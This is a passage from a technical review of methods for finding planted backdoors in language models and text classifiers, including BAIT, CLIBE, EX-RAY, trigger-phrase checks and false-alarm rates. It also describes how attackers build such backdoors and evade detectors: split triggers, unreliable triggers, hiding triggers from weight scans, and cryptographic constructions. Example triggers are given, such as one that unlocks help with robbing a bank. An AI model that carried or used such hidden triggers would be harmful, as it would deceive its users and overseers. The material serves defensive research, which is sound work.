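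In other respects the entrants had an easier task than most defenders, who would lack a list of target outputs, examples of triggers and, in many cases, the original model. Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the challenge did not test this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), whose author took part, suggests that the gap between forcing outputs and finding triggers grows with model size, though this too remains untested.

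The search for one target unexpectedly became much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the planted backdoors are connected inside the model. The speedup might help with detection, but a defender could use it only after finding a first genuine trigger.

### TrojAI's work on natural trojans in language models

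Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojan" for an unintended behaviour that a model learns from data nobody has tampered with, such as an image classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows. Their final report on TrojAI includes a study titled "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but all the triggers in its experiments were planted. It aimed to show how a planted trigger affects a model's attention, as a first step towards studying natural ones.

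The first experiment used a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters and the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the trigger was at the end of the request. The researchers calculated the share of attention that each word received from the words after it, averaged over all 1,024 attention heads, and found that the trigger's share was high. But they added together the attention to the trigger's seven tokens, which raises its total. The markers that separate turns in the conversation also received a lot of attention. The experiment tested only one request and had no clean model for comparison, so it provides little evidence about whether high attention identifies a trigger.

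The second experiment had better controls. It compared a clean Gemma-2 model of 9 billion parameters with two backdoored versions, one that gave condescending answers when the prompt contained "thick" and one that did so when it contained "seriously". It ran five prompts containing each word through all three models. Each word received more attention in the model where it was the trigger than in the other two. The prompts were the same for every model, so the word's ordinary meaning cannot explain the difference.

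This seems to conflict with the "double triangle" that Bullwinkel and colleagues found, in which the prompt attends little to the trigger. But the TrojAI averages also included the words of the response, which may attend to the trigger more than the prompt does. One study also used ordinary words within a sentence as triggers, while the other used an odd string at the front. Until someone measures both kinds of trigger in the same way, neither high nor low attention is a dependable sign of a planted trigger.

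The researchers conclude that the responses depend on the trigger, and they leave natural trojans to future work. It is therefore still unknown whether a word like "delicious" would receive the same extra attention in a clean model that had learned to rely on it.

To test directly how natural weaknesses affect detectors, the same report proposes scoring clean image models for such weaknesses and checking whether the models with the highest scores cause the most false alarms. For example, one clean classifier's accuracy on pictures of military facilities was markedly different when the pictures were taken between 8 and 9 o'clock. One could also deliberately strengthen accidental correlations when training clean models. A similar test on text classifiers could vary how often "delicious" appears in positive reviews.

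### Comparing a candidate with ordinary class differences

An antler-shaped pattern makes an image classifier output "deer" because antlers help distinguish deer from other animals, whereas a planted sticker that produces the same label has nothing to do with deer. *EX-RAY* (2021) uses this difference to separate natural triggers from planted ones.

The method first looks for the internal features that distinguish two classes. It takes an image $x_v$ from the class under attack and an image $x_t$ from the target class, and blends their features at one layer of the network:

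$$h' = (1-M)\cdot h(x_v) + M\cdot h(x_t)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, and $M$ is a mask that gives each feature a value from 0 (keep the feature from $x_v$) to 1 (replace it with the one from $x_t$), with values in between mixing the two. The first mask marks the features that have to be exchanged to account for the difference between the classes. The method makes a second mask in the same way, comparing clean images with the same images after the candidate trigger is applied. If the two masks are similar, the candidate works through ordinary class features and is probably natural.

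Suppose a layer has five features and the mask separating ships from deer is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). An antler pattern with the mask (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) uses the same features, so the method would rule it out as a trigger. A sticker with the mask (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.2) would remain a possible trigger.

K-Arm's symmetry check, by contrast, compares only the sizes of the triggers in the two directions. Comparing their features gives the defender a reason to reject a particular candidate. But if an attacker builds the trigger from genuine features of the target class, this comparison could lead the defender to reject the planted trigger. CSO-LLM, which applies a related idea to text, has the same weakness.

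### Checking a candidate phrase

A defender with a candidate phrase should begin with the easiest check, which is to add the phrase to inputs that the search did not use. A search that tries many candidates on a few inputs will find some that succeed by luck. Suppose the defender tests 250 candidates on 20 inputs, and each candidate works half the time. The chance that a particular candidate works on at least 15 inputs is about 2%, but the chance that at least one of the 250 does so is over 99%, if their results are independent. Most candidates that reached 15 by luck would do worse on a new set of inputs. The defender should also record how often the model gives the target output on the same inputs without the phrase.

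The new inputs should differ from the old ones in wording and subject, or they may share whatever quirk the phrase exploits. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) follows its trigger search with a verification stage that uses prompts reworded to keep their meaning and small changes designed to separate triggers from other adversarial strings. The paper describes this stage as critical and reports promising results on TrojAI models and on models with poisoned safety training. Even so, passing on varied inputs shows only that a phrase works generally, and "Tomatoes" would also pass.

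Next, the defender can delete the words one at a time to find out which of them matter. For a phrase $t$, the contribution of word $i$ is

$$d_i = \mathrm{ASR}(t) - \mathrm{ASR}(t_{-i})$$

where $t_{-i}$ is the phrase without that word. T-Miner's candidate "goto stuffed wonderful" contained one planted word, "stuffed". If its success rate collapsed without "stuffed" and hardly changed without "wonderful", praise alone could not explain the result. The opposite pattern would suggest that the phrase worked mainly because it was positive.

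Deleting words one at a time can mislead when the words are redundant. If any two words of a three-word trigger activate the backdoor, every word appears unnecessary. The defender should therefore also test the words singly and in pairs. PICCOLO's word-sensitivity test may help with a word that influences the model without changing the label. A phrase that stops working when any word is deleted could be either a trigger that requires an exact match or a fragile string that an optimiser tuned to this model.

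Replacing a word is a useful alternative to deleting it, since deletion also changes the length of the input. The replacement should be about as common as the original. For instance, in a separate TrojAI experiment on a model with the trigger "playfully", the researchers used "talkative" as a control because the two words were about equally frequent in their text.

The third check is to try the phrase on a clean model of the same family, trained for the same task. This is the best way to catch associations that come from ordinary data. If "delicious gem phenomenal" also flips the output of a clean restaurant-review classifier, the suspect model's response to it is no evidence of tampering. The clean model's training data has to be similar to the suspect's, because a model trained on film reviews might not react to "delicious", which would make an ordinary association look planted. The comparison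 also fails if the supposedly clean model inherited the same backdoor from a shared base model.

A harder problem is that the search tuned the phrase to the suspect model's weights. A universal adversarial phrase may exploit details of those weights and fail on a clean model whose own adversarial phrases are different. The defender should therefore run the whole search on the clean model as well, and compare the best phrase from each. With several clean models, this gives a simple statistical test. If the suspect were just another clean model, trained in the same way as $k$ others, the chance that its best phrase would be the strongest of all is

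$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Bringing this down to 5% takes 19 clean models. Repeating the search 20 times is practical with DBS, which takes minutes per model, but much less practical with CSO-LLM, which can take a day. The test can also miss a real backdoor, because a clean model's best phrase may work almost as well, as it did in CSO-LLM's film-review experiment.

The defender therefore also needs to examine how the phrase acts inside the model, as T-Miner's outlier test and CSO-LLM's penalty do. These checks can remove universal adversarial phrases that passed the tests on every new input. T-Miner compares the candidates with random phrases in the same range of lengths, since otherwise a candidate might stand out just for being longer.

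A phrase can occupy an unusual position inside the model without being the planted trigger, as "delicious gem phenomenal" did. Azizi and colleagues found that universal adversarial phrases usually belonged to a cluster, but some were outliers in a few models. An outlier test can also miss the trigger when it resembles the target class or when the attacker has trained the model to hide it. Even when the test correctly flags a backdoored model, the phrase it flagged may not be the trigger, as often happened with T-Miner when the trigger was made from common words.

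### How often a flag is right

A detector's false alarm rate matters more when few of the models it scans have a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, or 88%, and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were $f$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-f)^{13}$. The highest rate for which this chance is still at least 5% is

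$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

At the 95% confidence level, the results are compatible with false alarms on up to about 21% of clean models, though the true rate may be far lower.

Let $\pi$ be the share of scanned models that have a backdoor and $s$ the share of those that the scanner catches. The probability that a flagged model really has one is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

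Suppose a defender scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner catches 88 of the 100 backdoored models. At a false alarm rate of 21%, it also flags about 21,000 clean models, so only 0.4% of the models it flags have a backdoor. At a rate of 1%, it flags 999 clean models, and about 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

Nobody knows how common backdoors are, and the answer depends on where the models come from. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

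| Share of models with a backdoor | Flags that are right, at 21% false alarms | At 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 91% |

A flag is more likely to be correct on a model from an unknown uploader with a suspicious history than on a model chosen at random. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false alarm rate must be below about 0.09% for most flags to be correct. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

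Further checks can make up for some of this. If a second check passed 90% of planted triggers but only 5% of other phrases, about 79 of the 88 correct flags and 50 of the 999 false ones in the example would remain, so 61% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make errors independently. "Delicious gem phenomenal" shows how that assumption can fail, since it flipped most inputs and stood out inside the model for the same reason. The most useful second check is one that such a phrase would probably fail, such as the comparison with a clean model trained on similar reviews.

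## Triggers and models on which reconstruction fails

The checks on a candidate phrase help only if a search has produced one. Most searches require the defender to know what the backdoor makes the model do, and nearly all assume that the trigger is a phrase. An attacker can keep that behavior secret, use a trigger that isn't a phrase, or train the model to defeat a particular detector.

### When the target output is unknown

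A defender cannot repeat the trigger search for every possible output of a language model. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4\times10^{31}$ outputs of seven tokens, the length of a short slogan.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, first tried to find the trigger and the output together. A correct trigger should make the model give the same answer to every prompt, so this search adjusts a phrase $b$ until the model's predictions for the next token agree across prompts. It takes the most probable token as the first token of the target, appends it to each prompt and moves on to the second. At token $t$ the loss is

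$$L(b) = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{(i)} \,\|\, p_t^{(j)}\big) \;-\; \sum_i \sum_{k<t} \log p_k^{(i)}(\hat a_k)$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the model's distribution over token $t$ of its answer to prompt $i$ with the phrase added, and $\hat a_k$ are the target tokens already chosen. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. The first sum therefore penalises disagreement between prompts, and the second penalises a phrase that no longer produces the earlier tokens.

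Every new token adds a requirement that the same phrase has to meet. Shen and colleagues tested four optimisers (GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS) on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence defending animal cruelty. The loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved to a new token, and ended near 4.5 after 1,000 steps for all four. The planted trigger and target have a loss of about 0.1, so every optimiser missed a far better solution.

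### BAIT's search for the output

BAIT, from the same Purdue group as DBS, searches for the target output rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so poisoned examples train it to produce the target's first token after the trigger and then each target token after the previous ones. Clean examples rarely contain the same sequence, so training does little to make the later tokens depend on the trigger. If a defender begins the model's answer with the first target token, the model often completes the rest without the trigger in the prompt.

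Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned training examples, $m$ the length of the target and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the average probability that it gives the expected answer to a clean training prompt. The average probability of target token $t$, once the earlier ones are in place, is then

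$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

The last term in the denominator stands for clean examples that happen to contain the same opening tokens. It is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoning, a ten-token target, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

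The bound is too optimistic when the target begins with common words. It assumes that these words are no more likely in a normal answer than any random wrong token, but many normal answers begin with "We". The bound would also not hold for a model that had learned to check for the trigger before every token. Shen and colleagues compared the bound with measured probabilities in four models. It matched them closely in three and less closely in the fourth, which had the weakest backdoor.

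The defender doesn't know the first target token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. Put the token at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and measure the entropy of the result.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token. If it is 1 or more, abandon this opening token. In between, look one step ahead from each of the five most probable tokens and keep the one with the most confident continuation.
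4. Repeat until the model ends its answer or the text reaches 20 tokens.

The score of the finished text is the average probability of all its tokens except the first. BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the most probable next token was "are", at 0.26, followed by "have", at 0.17. A search that always took the most probable token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. BAIT also checked the token after each candidate. The most probable continuation of "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while that of "We have" was "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". From there the correct tokens ranked first. The low probability of "have" need not lower the score much. If nine later tokens each had a probability of 0.99,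 the average including "have" would be 0.91.

The paper gives the entropy after "We" as 0.65, which is why BAIT looked ahead. But under the paper's formula, probabilities of 0.26 and 0.17 for the top two tokens imply an entropy of at least 1.7, so BAIT should have stopped. Calculating the entropy for each prompt and then averaging the results could produce the lower figure.

BAIT needs to look ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of a token's probability. The estimated probability of "have" varied from 0.16 to 0.77 between groups of 20 prompts and settled at 0.68 with about 300. Looking ahead raised BAIT's ROC-AUC on two sets of ten models from 0.7 and 0.8 to 1.0.

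### How well BAIT works

The main test covered 122 open models in eight groups. BAIT's ROC-AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches that Shen and colleagues had adapted to look for the output as well as the trigger. BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. On a sample of 20 backdoored models, the outputs BAIT recovered averaged a BLEU overlap above 0.8 with the planted ones, while no other method exceeded about 0.2.

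The figure of 0.61 shows that the joint search works badly, but it does not measure how GCG or DBS would perform if the defender already knew the output. Nearly all the ROC-AUC figures equal the average of the share of backdoored models caught and the share of clean models passed, as happens when ROC-AUC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts. Calculating it from the underlying scores could have changed the gap.

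BAIT came first in round 19 of TrojAI, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, but Bullwinkel and colleagues later had less success with it on some of their own models. The round 19 models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and their triggers and targets were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Only 12 of these models appear in the main test.

BAIT recovers the backdoor's target output but not its trigger. A defender who knows the output can block it and infer what the attacker wanted, but still has to search for the trigger phrase. Knowing the output may not be enough to find the phrase, since entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the exact target outputs and still did not find the planted triggers.

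The method also needs an output that stays much the same. To test this, Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise a politician in 10 or 20 wordings. BAIT detected both models trained with 20% of the data poisoned, whose backdoors worked over 90% of the time, and recovered a garbled version of the praise. It missed both models trained with 10% poisoned, whose backdoors worked about half the time. BAIT can therefore handle some variety in wording, but all these outputs expressed one short thought. Insecure code gives BAIT no such sentence to complete, because the code differs from prompt to prompt.

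### Triggers that are not phrases

Some triggers have no fixed wording. An attacker can train a classifier to respond to a style, such as poetry, or to a sentence structure. One such backdoor responds to sentences that open with a subordinate clause, so "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" activates it, but the same sentence with its clauses reversed does not. Another backdoor responds to text continued by a language model, which tends to be more predictable than human writing. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these dynamic backdoors because the trigger's wording changes from one input to the next.

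DBS did well in an earlier test where the trigger was sentence structure, but Zeng and colleagues argue that this and similar successes depended on the clean sentences used in the search. With a few sets of sentences, PICCOLO and DBS can find words that flip the model's output on most of the sentences. With a randomly chosen set, they put the chance of reaching an 80% success rate at less than 5%. A defender would have to know the trigger to choose a favourable set.

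CLIBE changes the model instead of the input. Zeng and colleagues expect a backdoored model to contain neurons that respond to the trigger and are normally inactive on clean text. A small change to the weights may activate them without a trigger. The method has three steps:

1. Collect texts that the suspect model confidently assigns to one label, the source. They come from a general collection such as Wikipedia articles.
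2. Using at most 80 of them, adjust the weights in one attention layer until the model assigns these texts to another label, the target. A limit on the size of the change prevents the model from giving that label to everything.
3. Run the altered model on the remaining texts and see whether they also move to the target label.

In a clean model, the change should mostly fit the texts used to make it. In a backdoored one, it should work on other texts too. For each remaining text $x$, CLIBE calculates how far the target label $t$ leads the best alternative:

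$$d(x) = z_t(x) - \max_{y \neq t} z_y(x)$$

where $z_y(x)$ is the altered model's score for label $y$. It then sorts these leads into bins 0.5 wide and computes their entropy. If ten texts fall evenly into two bins, the entropy is 0.69, and if each falls into its own bin, it is 2.30. A value below 2.0 for any pair of labels means that the leads are unusually similar, and CLIBE reports a backdoor. In one toxicity classifier with a style trigger the entropy was 1.11, against 2.89 in a clean counterpart. Zeng and colleagues prefer entropy to the average lead because an attacker could train the backdoor to be less confident, but the leads would still cluster.

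The table gives the average ROC-AUC over eight combinations of dataset and architecture. The architectures are BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, and 40 backdoored models were trained for each combination and trigger type.

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-continued text | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Style | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Sentence structure | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

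DBS caught all 40 RoBERTa models that had a style trigger and were trained on film reviews, and it raised no false alarms on that dataset. It caught only one of the 40 trained on restaurant reviews. The film review result shows that a fixed set of words can stand in for a style on some datasets, though it does not refute the argument about clean sentences.

CLIBE had more difficulty when the trigger worked on only one class. In news classifiers, it detected 96% of such backdoors when the trigger was a writing style, but 58% when it was a sentence structure. Zeng and colleagues also extended CLIBE to small text generators (up to 1.3 billion parameters) that became toxic after a trigger, and it detected 80% to 100% of them, depending on the model. This version used a separate toxicity classifier to guide the changes to the weights, so the defender had to know what kind of misbehaviour to look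 for.

CLIBE identifies the labels involved but not the trigger's style or structure, so a defender has to guess the kind of trigger and test examples of it. Zeng and colleagues did this after CLIBE flagged three of 49 popular models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two had scores just below the threshold and made few errors on test triggers. The third, a toxicity classifier downloaded more than 190,000 times in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations. Zeng and colleagues suspect that someone planted this weakness, but a clean classifier might also miss an insult followed by several bland sentences.

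Their experiments did not include triggers based on topics or dates. Plain sampling had produced almost nothing related to the Harry Potter trigger in Haselhorst and colleagues' model, although activation matching did point to the theme. A date trigger is easy to recover if the model responds only to a fixed string such as "Current year: 2024", but a model that inferred the year from events in the prompt would have no such string to leak. A defender could still test for such a trigger, for example by putting the same request into prompts that imply different years and comparing the answers, but would first have to guess that the date matters.

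### Triggers split across the prompt

An attacker can also split the trigger across different parts of the input. In the composite backdoors that Shen and colleagues used for most of their tests, one phrase has to appear in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the other in the user's message. The training data includes examples that pair only one phrase with a normal answer, so neither phrase triggers the backdoor alone.

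This removes the partial successes that many searches depend on. A gradient search that adds words to the user's message would show little improvement even if it found that half of the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner takes unbroken runs of up to ten tokens from leaked text and tests them at the front of a prompt, but no such run is likely to contain both phrases. T-Miner handled scattered trigger words in its own tests, but those models had no training that penalised fragments.

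BAIT avoids the problem because it does not require the trigger. It detected 66 of the 67 models with composite backdoors, including all 12 of the larger ones (27 to 70 billion parameters), but did not identify either trigger phrase. To recover the phrases, a scanner could collect leaked fragments and test them in pairs, one in each position. Both phrases must have leaked for this to work, but the search is feasible, since 100 fragments make 9,900 ordered pairs of different fragments. Nobody seems to have tested this approach.

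### Backdoors that work only sometimes

An attacker who can try again does not need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97%. Reese and colleagues treat detecting backdoors with unreliable triggers as a separate problem and study it in question-answering models and language models.

Many methods reject these triggers at the testing stage. PICCOLO's direct test requires a phrase to flip more than 90% of the sentences, and a trigger that works half the time has about one chance in 5,000 of flipping 18 or more out of 20. The defender could instead test whether the phrase makes the target output more frequent than normal. Suppose the target output appears on 1% of inputs without the phrase. A phrase with no effect would coincide with the output on six or more of 20 inputs about three times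 in 100 million, while a trigger that works half the time would do so 98% of the time. Even a test of all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary would then have only about a 0.1% chance of a false hit, as long as ordinary tokens don't change the normal rate. Universal adversarial phrases do change it, so they would still need the usual checks.

A better test does not help if the search never reaches the trigger phrase. DBS assumes that the trigger has a very small loss, so it did badly when triggers worked only about half the time. The two models that BAIT missed in the test of varied wording also had trigger success rates of around 50%. CLIBE did better, though against stronger backdoors. When Zeng and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate for toxicity classifiers from 10% to 1%, the backdoors still worked 85% of the time and CLIBE detected 80% of the models.

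### Attackers who know the detector

Researchers who test a detector against an informed attacker usually find some way to weaken it. They have weakened gradient-based searches such as DBS, as well as T-Miner, whose generator often missed triggers made of common words.

Shen and colleagues also tested BAIT against an attacker who used extra training to weaken the link between one target token and the next. When the attacker altered only 2% of the training data, BAIT's score was low, but the backdoor hardly ever worked. Among models whose backdoor usually worked, the score fell below 0.9 only when the attacker had altered at least 40% of the data. At 40%, the model's performance on normal prompts was 67% of its original level, and the backdoor output appeared on 10% of prompts without the trigger, so users would probably notice something wrong.

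The score at that point was 0.8925, just below the threshold, while a clean model scored 0.35. A lower threshold would have flagged this model but might also have raised more false alarms. Heavier training of the same kind lowered the score to 0.76 and damaged the model further.

CLIBE also resisted most of Zeng and colleagues' attempts to evade it, though in one of them its detection rate for sentence-structure triggers fell to just over 70%. In both studies the detector's designers also designed the attacks, and someone else might find one with fewer drawbacks for the attacker. In Khilar's experiments, attackers hid the trigger from a scan of the weights without weakening the backdoor at all.

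### Backdoors built with cryptography

Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could defeat every possible detector. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier could then sell customers small changes to their applications, perhaps to the stated salary or address, that guarantee approval. The changes needed depend on the application and on a secret key, so there is no single trigger to recover. Someone who collected several altered applications could not use them to produce a new one that guarantees approval.

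A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It follows that no efficient method can reliably recover the trigger, because a method that found the trigger in the backdoored model and found nothing in the honest one would distinguish the two.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model if the defender can only query it. Finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ is then computationally infeasible. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. For a defender who also has the weights, the researchers proved undetectability only for a few special kinds of model.

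Kalavasis and colleagues extend the second result to neural networks in general, on two conditions. The first is that two cryptographic tools exist: one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its behavior. Researchers have proposed constructions of both, but their security rests on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. The second condition is that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets. For language models, the backdoor construction also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

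If these conditions hold, no practical scanner can find every backdoor, even with full access to the weights, so a scan that finds nothing cannot prove that a model is clean.

The results have little bearing on ordinary poisoning. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". An attacker who poisons training data relies on training to instill the backdoor, and the model often learns it imprecisely. It may respond to fragments of the trigger, reproduce poisoned examples, or complete the target output unprompted. The proofs give no reason to expect these traces to disappear from poisoned models.

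The condition about honest suppliers also matters in practice, because the proof compares a backdoored, obfuscated network with a clean, obfuscated one. Developers of open language models normally publish plain weights, so an obfuscated model would attract attention, and a buyer could refuse it. Refusing it would exclude this construction but not other kinds of tampering.

### Closed models, cost and TrojAI's verdict

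Most of the methods need the model's weights or activations, which customers of a closed service do not have. BAIT needs only the probability of each next token. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service. The service revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, yet BAIT detected all three backdoors. It recovered two of the planted outputs exactly and five of the seven tokens in the third. Three clean models fine-tuned in the same way scored far below the threshold. BAIT could not work in this form on a service that returns only finished text.

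Scanning time depends on the method. BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies because it tries every token as an opening. It took about five minutes on average to scan a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size with a 256,000-token vocabulary. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models took between 54 and 77 minutes. CSO-LLM needed almost a day for a much smaller model. CLIBE takes 6 to 13 minutes for a BERT-sized classifier, depending on the number of labels. A classifier with $K$ labels has $K(K-1)$ label pairs to examine, although CLIBE drops the least promising pairs early when there are four or more labels.

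Reese and colleagues rated trigger inversion highly overall, although moving a method from one kind of AI to another took the teams significant work. They were much more pessimistic about large language models. They call the models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and an attacker can use an abstract concept or a conversation's context as the trigger.

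The first reason applies to methods that search through possible inputs. BAIT avoids most of that search by completing the output, and the 2026 scanner does so by sampling leaked text. BAIT had a perfect score in TrojAI's own round 19, and the scanner recovered the full trigger from most of the fixed-output models it was tested on. The verdict is therefore too pessimistic for a fixed phrase that produces a fixed output, at least at the model sizes tested (up to 70 billion parameters for BAIT and 14 billion for the scanner).

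No published method has yet recovered an abstract trigger from a large language model when the defender knew neither the trigger nor the output, although activation matching has come close by indicating the trigger's theme. The scanner's fixed-output models all had the same conspicuous trigger, and BAIT's targets were short and nearly constant. CLIBE can detect abstract triggers but cannot identify them. Its main results also come from classifiers hundreds of times smaller than the largest models BAIT scanned.
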